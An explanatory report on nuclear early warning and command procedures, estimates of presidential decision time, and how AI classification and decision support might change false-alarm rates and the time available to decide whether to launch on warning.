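# Automated early warning, decision time and false alarms in nuclear crises

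## How nuclear attack warning and the launch decision work

Nuclear early warning means detecting a missile or bomber attack soon enough for a government to respond before the weapons arrive. An early warning system is made up of the satellites, radars, computers and staff that do this. The United States and Russia have run such systems since the Cold War, and China is building one. In each country, the early warning system is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which the state uses to warn its leaders, decide on nuclear use and send the order. American NC3 consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

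Computers have been part of this work almost from the beginning. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces the American system to 1955, when the United States and Canada began building a line of fifty-seven radar stations around the Arctic Circle to watch for Soviet bombers. Around the same time, one of the first computer networks began to connect warning posts with the centres that directed fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. In 1957 the Soviet Union developed an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States in under thirty minutes and which the Arctic radars could not detect. The US Air Force completed a set of missile-warning radars in 1961 and added infrared satellites in the 1970s. Satellites and radars still make up the system.

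### From the launch to the warning centre

American warning of a missile attack starts with satellites that detect the hot exhaust plume of a large rocket engine, which stands out in infrared light. They watch from two kinds of orbit. A satellite in geosynchronous orbit keeps pace with the turning Earth and can watch the same region all the time, while one in a highly elliptical orbit has long views of the far north. The U.S. Space Force fact sheet *Space Based Infrared System* describes two sensors on each of the current geosynchronous satellites. One continuously scans the Earth for launches, and the other can point quickly and repeatedly at areas of particular interest. Onboard processors pick out likely events and send them to the ground along with the raw data. The satellites see a missile best during the first few minutes of flight, while its engines burn.

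Most of what the satellites detect poses no threat, and much of the skill in early warning therefore lies in recognising what can be dismissed. Peter Hayes, director of the Nautilus Institute, a nuclear security research group, obtained the missile warning procedures issued in 2011 by US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands American nuclear forces. Newer procedures may have replaced them, but they remain the most detailed public account of how the warning staff work. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, Hayes (2026) cites a figure of six to twenty missiles in an uneventful shift at the Colorado base that operates the satellites, and hundreds in a day during recent wars. The staff must also contend with the aurora, solar glare and jet afterburners.

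Ground stations pass the satellite data simultaneously to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly from Colorado; STRATCOM in Nebraska; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Radar detects the missile later, once it has climbed above a station's horizon. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, lists five main radar sites, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts. These are phased-array radars, whose antennas stand still while computers steer the beam by changing the timing of the signals, so one radar can follow many objects while still searching for others. The computers sort the objects by type and calculate where each missile came from and where it will land. The U.S. Space Force's official fact sheet, *Upgraded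 Early Warning Radars*, describes the operation as "semi-automatic", with trained staff providing "a final check of the validity of warnings".

That check continues at the warning centres. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its public handbook, divides the process into surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. Surveillance means gathering and reporting events from the sensors. Correlation combines those reports with one another and with intelligence. In the warning step, staff study automated displays and speak to the sensor sites to find out whether the information is valid. Assessment is an estimate of how likely an attack is to be in progress. For North America, the commander of NORAD makes this estimate, using the sensor data and the commander's own judgement of them.

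The central rule, dual phenomenology, requires two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar, to confirm an attack. False alarms from both at once should be very rare because different things cause them. For example, sunlight can dazzle an infrared sensor, but it does not produce a radar echo.

But the rule protects only to the extent that the two sources are independent. A common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly independent checks fail together, can occur after the sensors send their reports, for instance in a computer that handles both sets. Satellites also report before ground radars, and Knight-Boyle points out that a president under pressure might order a launch before the radars report. Even together, the sensors can confirm only that missiles are flying, not whether they carry nuclear or conventional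 warheads or why they were fired.

### From the conference to the launch order

If the warning teams are confident enough in the report, their commanders set up an emergency conference, a secure call that brings in progressively more senior people. Knight-Boyle interviewed Robert Kehler, a retired general who once headed STRATCOM, and Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, about how the call would unfold. In an apparent all-out surprise attack, the STRATCOM commander or the officer in charge of the Pentagon command centre would probably bring in the president immediately. In other cases, the secretary of defense or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would join first and ask for the president if necessary. Officers would also be more willing to notify the president if the country were already in a crisis with the apparent attacker.

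The president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's briefing on launch authority explains that advisers may offer advice, but the president needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. A military aide, always nearby, carries a briefcase called the "football", which holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strike plans. Jimmy Carter complained that the original plans were too dense for a quick decision, and planners then reduced them to a plain list of options. STRATCOM can also draw up a new option during a crisis, but only a small one would be ready in time. When the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the emergency conference becomes a formal decision conference.

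To order a launch, the president proves their identity by reading out a code from a card called the "biscuit". The command centre then converts the order into an encrypted message of reportedly about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Crews at the missile bases and on submarines compare the message's authentication codes with sealed ones from their own safes. For land-based missiles, five crews of two officers each share control of fifty missiles. The crews turn their keys at the appointed time, and each crew's turn counts as one vote. Two votes are enough to launch the missiles even if the other three crews refuse, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

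Before the president gives an order, people check whether the warning is true. Afterwards they check whether the order is genuine, so a false warning has to be caught before the order goes out. Military lawyers vet the plans in advance, and officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but Kehler and Weaver expect serious questioning mainly when a president demands a strike unprompted. There would be little opportunity for it if missiles appeared to be on their way. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, has described the system as "designed for speed and decisiveness".

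### What a leader can do with a warning

The warning described so far is tactical warning, which means warning that missiles have already been launched. Strategic warning comes from intelligence and forecasts, and tells leaders that an attack may be coming but has not begun. The evidence might be submarines leaving port in unusual numbers, or intercepted orders. In practice the two kinds of warning can overlap. Hayes notes that STRATCOM's definition of strategic warning covers anything from minutes to more than days before hostilities, and a reviewer of Hayes's study objected that this mixes two ideas with very different timescales. Strategic warning also makes people readier to believe a tactical warning, because they already expect an attack.

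A leader who receives tactical warning has two broad choices. Launch on warning, which American sources also call launch under attack, means firing one's own missiles after an attack is detected and before it lands. Riding out an attack means waiting until warheads have exploded before deciding how to retaliate. The choice matters most for land-based missiles, because their silos are in known places and an enemy can aim at them. Submarines at sea would probably survive, and bombers can leave their bases early.

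Decision time is the time between a leader's first briefing on an attack and the last moment at which an order could still take effect before impact. Analysts commonly estimate that an American president would have less than ten minutes. Decision time matters chiefly to a state that wants to keep the option of launching on warning. A leader who has decided to ride out the attack faces no such deadline, as long as the leader or a successor survives and can still send orders.

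Critics of launch on warning argue that the deadline for deciding is itself dangerous. The United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and launching promptly in response to one of them would have started a nuclear war. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, and the analyst Tom Collina, both quoted by Knight-Boyle, go further, arguing that American policy drives a president towards launching because missiles still in their silos when an attack arrives would be lost. Defenders reply that having prompt options doesn't oblige anyone to use them. They think a president and advisers would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack, and that an enemy who must reckon with both a prompt and a delayed response is easier to deter. Both sides accept that a president may wait, but they disagree about how much pressure to launch the exposed silos and prepared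 plans would create, which the formal rules don't settle.

### False alarms and missed attacks

A false alarm is a warning of attack when there is no attack, and the opposite error is a missed attack. With any given detector, making one error less likely makes the other more likely. Suppose a computer scores each flash of heat by how closely it resembles a missile launch, and staff report everything above a certain score. If they lower that threshold, they will catch fainter launches but also report more solar glare, and if they raise it, they will report less glare but may overlook a real missile. Only better sensors, better analysis or a second independent source can reduce both errors at once.

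STRATCOM's 2011 procedures name three roles in warning: detecting an event against background noise, distinguishing threatening events from harmless ones, and notifying the command centres. The procedures acknowledge that, for each role, staff can adjust the balance between doing the job and producing anomalous reports, but can never eliminate the risk of such reports.

The balance between speed and accuracy depends on what the warning is for. For short-range missiles in a regional war, commanders have adopted what they call "assured" warning, in which they put speed first and accept a greater likelihood of false reports. Troops who take shelter because of a false report lose only a few minutes. The procedures for an attack on North America leave little room for error, because a mistake could be far more serious. Yet the same satellites and some of the same ground stations serve both purposes,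 and Hayes worries that a regional error could spread to the strategic system. Under the regional procedures, an operator in peacetime must take two separate actions to release a missile report, which guards against sending one by accident. In a crisis or war, when a mistaken report would be most believable, the site commander may reduce this to one.

Nuclear forces face a related conflict, the "always/never" requirement. Weapons must always be ready when the president orders their use, and must never go off by accident or without authority. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, cite the political scientist Scott Sagan's judgement that fully meeting both demands is impossible. They expect governments to balance the demands differently, because a state that doubts its weapons would survive a first strike has more reason to accept risky automation than one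 that feels secure.

### Russia and China

Russia's chain looks much like the American one, with infrared satellites, large radars and a briefcase that accompanies the president. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff also have briefcases, and outsiders do not know for certain whether the president could launch without those two officials. Former Soviet officers have described a semi-automatic system, Perimeter, for retaliating if an attack killed the leadership. The American chain has no comparable system.

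Far less is public about China. It has long declared that it will not use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it planned to ride out an attack and retaliate later, which made a few minutes of warning much less important. The warning satellites and radars it has since acquired could support launch on warning. According to a 2019 Nautilus Institute workshop report, the United States has to work around a vast stock of decades-old equipment as it modernises, while China is adding current technology to a much simpler system. But operators of newer equipment have had less time to learn how it fails.

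### Four jobs for a machine

People who discuss "AI in nuclear weapons" often do not distinguish between four jobs that automation can do: sensing and tracking, classifying an event, advising a person, and carrying out a launch.

Computers have done the sensing and tracking for decades. People cannot find a missile's exhaust plume in a satellite's data stream or steer a radar beam in millionths of a second, and hardly anyone proposes returning this work to them.

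Classifying an event means deciding what the sensors have found and whether it is a threat. Radar software already distinguishes types of object and predicts points of impact, but people still judge whether a set of tracks amounts to a real attack. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an analysis for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) also describes detection as semi-automated and interpretation as human, and sets out how AI might change that division. A program could, for example, compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. Agahi cautions, however, that judging whether a launch is a threat takes political and military context, which such a program may lack.

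A decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives a person an assessment or recommendation, which they may accept or reject. In a nuclear crisis, it might estimate the probability that the warning is real, summarise intelligence for a briefing or rank the possible responses.

Automating the launch itself would mean that a machine fired nuclear weapons without a person's approval, and governments have come closest to agreement on ruling this out. Since 2022, the United States has promised as a matter of policy to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a machine cannot complete an action without a person's approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) cites a joint American and Chinese statement of 2024 on keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

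The present dispute is therefore mostly about classifying and advising, and a promise to keep a human in the loop does not resolve it. A president sees an assessment that other people and machines have prepared, not the missile plume or radar echo itself, and can have full formal authority with almost no independent way to question that assessment.

Older automation follows if-then rules that engineers wrote by hand, so it always gives the same answer to the same input, but it copes badly with situations its designers did not foresee. Neural networks learn patterns from data. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, notes that people find it hard to reconstruct how a network reached its answer, and that there have been too few nuclear crises to supply much training data.

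### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. A person may act on a wrong alert, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign, or fail to act because no alert comes, as when a driver misses an obvious turning because the satnav didn't announce it. Horowitz and colleagues cite flight-simulator experiments in which people with a very good but imperfect automated aid made both kinds of mistake.

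Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgement. For example, someone who stops trusting a weather app after it misses one downpour, and judges by looking at the sky instead, will probably get caught in the rain more often. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing each make mistakes. Horowitz and colleagues describe these experiments under the heading of a "trust gap".

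In a warning centre, automation bias could lead to a launch in response to a false alarm. Algorithm aversion could lead an officer to dismiss a true warning or to ignore a program that had correctly identified a false one. Training people simply to distrust the machine would reduce errors from automation bias but increase those from algorithm aversion.

Messmer hopes that faster analysis could give leaders longer to decide, whereas Anthony Cotton, as head of STRATCOM, spoke of using AI to "accelerate human decision-making". It is unclear whether any minutes a computer saved would give the president more time to think. It is also unclear how often people would refuse to believe a machine's false warning of an attack.

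## How many minutes a leader has, and what faster analysis would change

A missile launched from Russia could reach the United States in around thirty minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service, and one fired from a submarine near the American coast might take half that time. Warning takes up the first of those minutes, and the American missiles need the last of them to leave their silos and get clear. Decision time is what remains:

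decision time = flight time − time before the first briefing − time to carry out the order

Estimates of how long a leader would have to decide how to respond to a missile from Russia differ widely. Andrew Brown, in a brief for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, quotes a figure of at most twelve minutes. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and later a prominent critic of high alert, estimated at most ten, as The Japan Times (2017) reported. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. Governments have published very little about how long each step takes, so outsiders have to guess.

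### Two time budgets

The last step is the best documented. A declassified 1975 report by Project RAND, a US Air Force research programme, estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision (National Security Archive, 2019). Andrew Brown gives two minutes for the launch process alone, but warheads arriving just after that could still destroy missiles close to the ground. If the order and the escape take seven minutes, a president facing missiles with a thirty-minute flight has to decide by minute twenty-three. If the briefing and decision take Blair's ten minutes, the briefing has to begin by minute thirteen.

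The breakdown of those first thirteen minutes is a guess: one minute for detection, four for assessment, and eight for convening the emergency conference and starting the briefing. A missile from a nearby submarine would arrive before staff finished these steps at that pace, so another case assumes that they hurry and bring in the president almost at once.

| Minutes | Missile from Russia | Submarine missile, same pace | Submarine missile, hurried |
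|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Detecting the launch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Assessing whether it is an attack | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Convening the call and starting the briefing | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Sending the order and getting missiles away | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Decision time | 10 | none (5 too few) | 2 |
| Decision time if assessment is one minute shorter | 11 | none (4 too few) | 3 |
| Decision time if assessment is two minutes shorter | 12 | none (3 too few) | 4 |

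Each minute saved by faster analysis goes to the president, because the missile's flight time stays the same. Against a missile from Russia, saving two minutes gives the president a fifth more time. Against the submarine missile, it is either no use or doubles the time available, depending on how quickly everything else happens. If the last step took two minutes instead of seven, all the figures would rise by five minutes, and the submarine missile at the ordinary pace would leave exactly zero. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives a similar range, from up to half an hour for an intercontinental missile, on optimistic assumptions, to effectively nothing for one fired from close by.

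Officials have sometimes been confident that a launch decision could be made and carried out within minutes. In 1961 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara told a senator that fifteen minutes' warning was enough to assess the evidence, hold a conference with the president, send the order, and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles, but he did not say how much of that time the president would have to think.

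Software cannot shorten every part of the assessment. A faster computer can analyse a radar track sooner, but only after the missile has climbed above the radar's horizon. The missile-warning radars of the early 1960s gave about fifteen minutes' notice of an attack by intercontinental missiles, so half the flight was over before they could confirm anything. If radars still give roughly that much notice, the briefing at minute thirteen would rest on satellites alone, and a president who insisted on dual phenomenology would have to wait for the radars.

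Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation, properly used, gives leaders more time. Software can process warning data sooner, and it can also shorten the steps between an order and a launch, which lets a president decide later. After the Cold War, for example, Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other, and each could reportedly restore the wartime targets in ten seconds. Horowitz and colleagues think this speed helped make both leaderships comfortable with the change. But they also recognize that a launch process with fewer steps has fewer places to stop a mistake.

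### How the saved minutes could disappear

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, call the expected gain in decision time an illusion. Even a very accurate system will occasionally report missiles that do not exist, and because one such report could start a nuclear war, somebody has to check the system's warnings. Checking takes longer when nobody can see how the system reached its answer. If the software saves two minutes but adds three minutes of checking, the president has one minute less to decide.

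The arithmetic is right, but Amoroso and colleagues have no measurements of the time saved or the time spent on extra checks. Warning staff already question their computers' output, so only additional checking should count against the saving, and they could do some of it while waiting for the radars. The argument does not establish that leaders would have less time overall, but it is a good reason to time the whole process, including the checks, before anyone promises a president more minutes.

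Faster analysis could also tempt commanders to raise the alarm earlier, on weaker evidence. In Barrett and colleagues' model, a state that acts on one kind of sensor has more time to decide than a state that waits for two, but it also has more false alarms. They assume that the United States and Russia require both kinds in calm periods and only one in a crisis. They take this assumption from earlier analysts and acknowledge that outsiders disagree about actual practice. If commanders did call the president at the first infrared signal, the president would have more minutes but would spend some of them on a question that the warning staff used to settle before calling. The trade-off between speed and error is well established, but it is conjecture that faster software would push commanders towards speed. They could just as well call the president at the usual moment and use the saved minutes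 to check the evidence again.

Forecasting software could advise a leader to act before anyone has launched, so that the decision no longer falls in the minutes after a launch. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study Congress requested in 2018, recommends better warning of an enemy's preparations, so that advisers could draw up options early and have more time to discuss them once an attack began. But leaders who took a forecast as grounds for striking first would be deciding on much poorer evidence than a tactical warning provides. Horowitz and colleagues point out that there are no data on what precedes a pre-emptive nuclear attack, so neither a programmer nor a learning algorithm can identify which signs to look for. A country preparing to strike first may also look the same as one preparing to launch on warning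 because it fears being struck. These are strong reasons to expect such forecasts to be unreliable. How leaders would respond to one is harder to say, and the main precedent is a Soviet program of the 1980s.

Another worry is that people will come to expect a faster answer. Some evidence for this comes from conventional war. Amoroso and colleagues cite Israeli sources who told journalists that officers reviewing computer-generated targets in Gaza felt pressure to keep up with the machine. American critics raised a similar concern about AI targeting at a Washington hearing (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Pentagon has also set a latency target for the software that fuses its threat data.

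The comparison with targeting is imperfect, however. In Gaza, according to the same sources, reviewers hurried because their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. In a missile attack, the missile's flight time sets the deadline, and a president who has twelve minutes may take all twelve. Faster analysis would lead the president to take less time only if advisers treated a quick assessment as a demand for a quick reply. Some of the thirty specialists at a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) expected this to happen, and *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that decision-support systems may speed up decisions to use force and bias them towards aggression. For nuclear warning, this is still expert opinion, and simulated crises with deadlines can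 test it only in part. A rival might also hurry its own preparations because it thought the other side could now decide in three minutes, but this is even more speculative.

Faster analysis can also help an enemy find targets, and fear of this might make waiting seem unsafe. A World Economic Forum article (2018), which quotes Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, describes a surveillance system so thorough that a rival believes it could lose its whole arsenal in a first strike. The flight time would be the same, but a leader who thought the enemy had located the country's hidden missiles might be unwilling to wait for confirmation of an attack, or even for the enemy to launch.

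Horowitz and colleagues are cautious about whether such systems would work, because an attacker has to follow a mobile launcher or a submarine continuously until a weapon reaches it. But the fear can exist even if the systems don't work, and there is evidence that it does. Horowitz and colleagues cite research on Chinese officials who worry more about missing a surprise attack than about a false alarm, and who want AI decision support partly so that their forces can identify and respond to an attack sooner. This evidence doesn't show whether such a leader would fire earlier.

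Finally, faster analysis could strain the president's attention. Slovic and Lin (2026), in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article called *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, expect present AI systems to speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information, even while people keep the final decision. In one of their examples, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official reads the movement as possible preparation for an attack. The official has received the information before anyone could put it in context.

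Slovic and Lin support their argument with a survey experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults. It described a winnable ground war with Iran and offered a nuclear strike on a city that would end the war sooner and spare American troops. Support was 31.6 per cent among participants who read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and still 27.6 per cent among those who read that it would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both strikes together, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1 per cent, but the share choosing either strike rose to 40 per cent.

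The experiment is good evidence that accurate figures do not guarantee good judgement, and that the list of options affects the choice. Software that ranks responses for a president would have the same kind of influence. But the participants were members of the public who did not have to consider incoming missiles, and the experiment varied the death toll and the options, not the speed or quantity of information. Information overload in a nuclear crisis is still plausible, and Chambers and colleagues list it as a cause of miscalculation, separate from shortage of time. If it happens, the remedy is a shorter briefing, which software could help write or could make worse.

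Slovic and Lin therefore do not dispute the arithmetic of the time budget. They object that a leader might use twelve minutes no better than ten, and that a faster exchange of moves and reactions could bring a crisis to a launch warning sooner. Horowitz and colleagues share part of this concern. They warn that conventional forces fighting at machine speed could escalate a war by accident, so in their view automation can save minutes inside the warning centre but leave hours or days less time in the wider crisis.

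### Whether the deadline is real

The deadline applies only to a state that wants to launch before the enemy's warheads land. The Congressional Research Service (2018) observed that a president could delay the American response and rely on submarines and bombers. If enough weapons survive, a state loses relatively little by waiting, and it avoids launching on a false alarm, which nobody could undo. American officials have nevertheless kept the option of launching on warning since the late 1970s, after a debate that began before most of the missiles were in their silos.

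In 1970 Harold Brown, later Jimmy Carter's secretary of defense, gave the main reason for having the option to launch promptly. An enemy planning to destroy the Minuteman missiles on the ground has to consider that they may be launched before its warheads arrive, which makes the attack risky and unattractive. Chambers and colleagues defend the option on similar grounds. A prompt strike might also destroy weapons that the enemy had not yet fired. Surviving submarines cannot do that if their orders arrive hours later, when those weapons may have been used or moved.

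Submarines also need someone to give the order to launch. Admiral James Winnefeld, who once commanded NORAD, writes in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019) that if an attack killed the president before any decision, it would be very difficult to get a usable order from a successor. This is the best argument for deciding quickly, and it has little to do with the silos. A missile fired at Washington from a nearby submarine threatens the person who decides and leaves the least time to decide.

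Opponents of launch on warning have mostly objected to the quality of the warning. William Odom, an officer on Carter's White House staff, argued in 1979 that the sensors were not good enough to confirm that the American silos were under attack. He added that the missiles launched in reply would hit empty Soviet silos, which weakens the claim that a prompt strike limits damage, at least if the enemy has fired nearly everything. Paul Nitze, a hawkish veteran official, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. McNamara reportedly told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and John F. Kennedy held office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to ensure enough survived.

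Ronald Reagan chose a compromise in his directive on nuclear planning, which declared that the United States would not irrevocably rely on launch on warning but would leave Soviet planners very uncertain about how it would respond. The threat of a launch is credible only if the president can launch in time, so the forces and procedures must stay ready, and the president faces the deadline whether or not policy requires a launch. George W. Bush criticised high alert as a candidate, and Barack Obama wanted a smaller role for launch on warning, but neither ended the posture.

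Critics have often proposed making missiles slower to launch, for instance by storing the warheads separately. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) sees no appreciable security benefit in keeping missiles on high alert. The Obama administration's 2010 nuclear review had objected that in a crisis an enemy might attack before the United States had finished readying its missiles again. That objection has force against measures like separate storage, but much less against a decision to wait, because missiles can stay ready while the president plans not to launch them immediately.

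Winnefeld proposes an arrangement of this kind, called "decide under attack". A president unsure of a warning could order a retaliation that would begin only some hours later, using submarines, bombers and whatever land-based missiles survived. If the warning turned out to be false, the president would cancel the order. If it was true and the president died, the forces would carry out the order. Winnefeld would keep the option of an immediate launch for when the warning is certain. He concedes that the plan could fail if, after a false warning and a delayed order, the president were incapacitated with no successor at hand or the whole command system broke down in peacetime. He judges that combination far less likely than a president being unsure in the few minutes available. Former Soviet officers have described Perimeter as another way to relieve a leader of the pressure to launch on an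 ambiguous warning.

Andrew Brown would go further and have presidents plan to withhold retaliation for days or longer. Chambers and colleagues advise against giving up prompt use, even in only some circumstances, but they too recommend protecting the forces and the command system so that a president has less reason to hurry. A Hudson Institute paper argues that missile defences and sturdier command systems could make riding out an attack a credible option, "arguably for the first time in decades". The disagreement is more about whether a president or successor could still reach the submarines after an attack than about the submarines themselves, which nearly everyone expects to survive. Spending on communications that survive an attack could add more decision time than spending on faster analysis, because a reliable way of ordering retaliation later could move the deadline by hours, whereas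 saving two minutes in assessment would not move it. The Federation of American Scientists' workshop found no agreed American method for comparing AI with such alternatives.

Better warning has helped create the deadline that leaders face. According to the National Security Archive, Soviet leaders at first ruled out launching on warning because their sensors were too poor, and they valued riding out an attack because it gave them time to decide. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet planning as the sensors improved, although few Soviet documents are available to confirm this. Launch on warning also became more established in US policy and launch crew training after infrared satellites entered service in the early 1970s. A state that now plans to ride out an attack because it cannot trust its warning might likewise adopt launch on warning if software made that warning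 faster and more convincing, and its leader would then have a few minutes to decide instead of no deadline.

The case for waiting is weakest for a country that has no submarines, or whose submarines are few or easy to find. Its leaders would value the extra minutes most but would be least able to use them to check whether the warning was true.

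## How likely a warning is to be true

An early warning system can be very accurate and still be wrong almost every time it reports an attack. Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a low rate of false alarms produces many more false warnings than true ones. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the chance that a particular alarm is true:

chance that the alarm is true = (a × d) ÷ (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

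Here *a* is the chance of an attack that day before taking the alarm into account, *d* is the share of attacks the system detects, and *f* is the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack.

Suppose, for illustration, that a system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and that the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. A million such days, or about 2,700 years, would bring one attack and about 1,000 false alarms, so an alarm would be true about 0.1 per cent of the time. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in 1,000 a day, true and false alarms become about equally common, and an alarm from the same system would be true about half the time.

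Two advisers who agree about the equipment can therefore disagree about whether an alarm is true. If one puts the chance of an attack that day at one in 10,000 and the other at one in 100, the formula gives a 9 per cent chance that the warning is true for the first and 91 per cent for the second. Neither adviser can look up the chance of an attack, and Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1995), in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, warn that the evidence for such probabilities may be so thin that the figures are "fuzzy". The details of a warning also matter. A report of five missiles is weaker evidence of an attack than a report of 500 because few people would start a nuclear war with five, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reasoned in 1983.

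American practice once roughly allowed for the chance of an attack. According to Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and any two of these were enough for a high-confidence report. In a crisis the intelligence would already point to an attack, so an alarm from a single sensor, even a false one, could have been enough to produce such a report. In the example above, an alarm like this has only an even chance of being true. NORAD also feared sabotage, and in a crisis it would have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

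### Two sensors and one fault

An alarm is far more likely to be true if a second sensor confirms it and the two sensors' errors are independent, which is the reasoning behind dual phenomenology. Suppose the system in the example is a satellite network, and add a radar network with the same error rates. Both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days, about as often as an attack. An alarm from both on an ordinary day would therefore be true about half the time, compared with 0.1 per cent of the time for an alarm from one network alone.

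Suppose that common-cause failures make one false alarm in ten appear on both sensors. A million days would then produce about 100 joint false alarms instead of one, and a confirmed alarm would be true only about 1 per cent of the time.

| Source of the alarm | True on an ordinary day | True in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two independent sensors | 50% | 99.9% |
| Two sensors that share one false alarm in ten | 1% | 91% |
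| Two sensors that share every false alarm | 0.1% | 50% |

Better sensors cannot make up for errors that they share. If a second, independent sensor also raises the alarm, the odds that the alarm is true are multiplied by 990, which is the probability of detecting a real attack (0.99) divided by the probability of a false alarm (0.001). If one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms also occurs on the second, the odds are multiplied by only about ten, however accurate the second sensor is otherwise.

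Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, examined this problem in 1987. According to the summary in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (Hayes, 2018), he worried less about separate sensors making the same mistake than about sensors disagreeing. The instruments of the time were too imprecise for their reports to match, so a commander would normally have to draw a conclusion from a mixture of true and false data. Beyond some point, adding sensors could make both false alarms and missed attacks more likely, because there would be more contradictions to resolve and more complicated data-processing equipment.

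An AI model that combined satellite and radar reports, and perhaps intelligence, into a single assessment would help with Carter's contradictions, but it could become a source of common-cause failure. If the model has learned to mistake some unusual pattern for an attack, that pattern will produce a wrong assessment even if the sensors are working perfectly. A president who is told that satellites and radars agree may be getting only that one model's assessment. In the worst case, the second sensor adds no information, as in the last row of the table.

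Something similar happened without AI in June 1980, when a faulty chip put false missile counts on screens at several American command centres while the sensors showed no attack. Pavel Podvig, an analyst of nuclear forces, reconstructs the episode in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). Operators gave the numbers a lot of weight even though they could see data directly from some of the sensors. Podvig asks what would happen if the screen showed an assessment from a sophisticated AI program instead. A call to NORAD might not settle whether the warning was true if nobody there knew how the program had reached its assessment.

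After the 1980 alarms, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. A backup AI model would need to differ from the main model just as much. Two models that learned from the same data could make the same mistake, so their agreement would be little evidence that a warning was true. Giving the warning staff each sensor's own report alongside the fused assessment would be safer, although they would have to deal with any contradictions themselves.

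Fusion also creates a risk of counting the crisis twice. Suppose the program already allows for the crisis and reports a 50 per cent chance of attack. A president who does not know this might make the same allowance again, which would raise the figure to 99.9 per cent with no new evidence.

### What a classifier could improve

A machine-learning classifier is a program that learns from examples to sort events into types, such as "missile" and "not a missile". The main argument for using one is that it could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, which moving a threshold cannot do. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) makes this argument and adds that a missed attack may make an enemy's first strike more likely to succeed.

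Agahi describes comparison with known launches and the detection of faulty sensors, as well as software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the U.S. Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks.

In the example, a classifier that removed nine out of ten false alarms without missing any more attacks would raise the probability that a single sensor's alarm is true from 50 to 91 per cent in a crisis, but only from 0.1 to 1 per cent on an ordinary day. The benefit also depends on which false alarms the classifier removes. If it removed only those that affect one sensor, such as those from solar glare, and not those caused by faults the sensors share, an alarm from both sensors on an ordinary day would still be true only about 1 per cent of the time. Detecting faulty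 equipment may therefore help more than better missile recognition, especially as technical failures caused several of the past false alarms.

Whether engineers can build such a classifier depends on what they want it to recognise. They have plenty of data on missile launches, since American satellites detect several even in a quiet shift, but no recording of a nuclear attack on a country with a modern warning system. They can simulate such an attack, but the simulation will include only what they thought to put in it.

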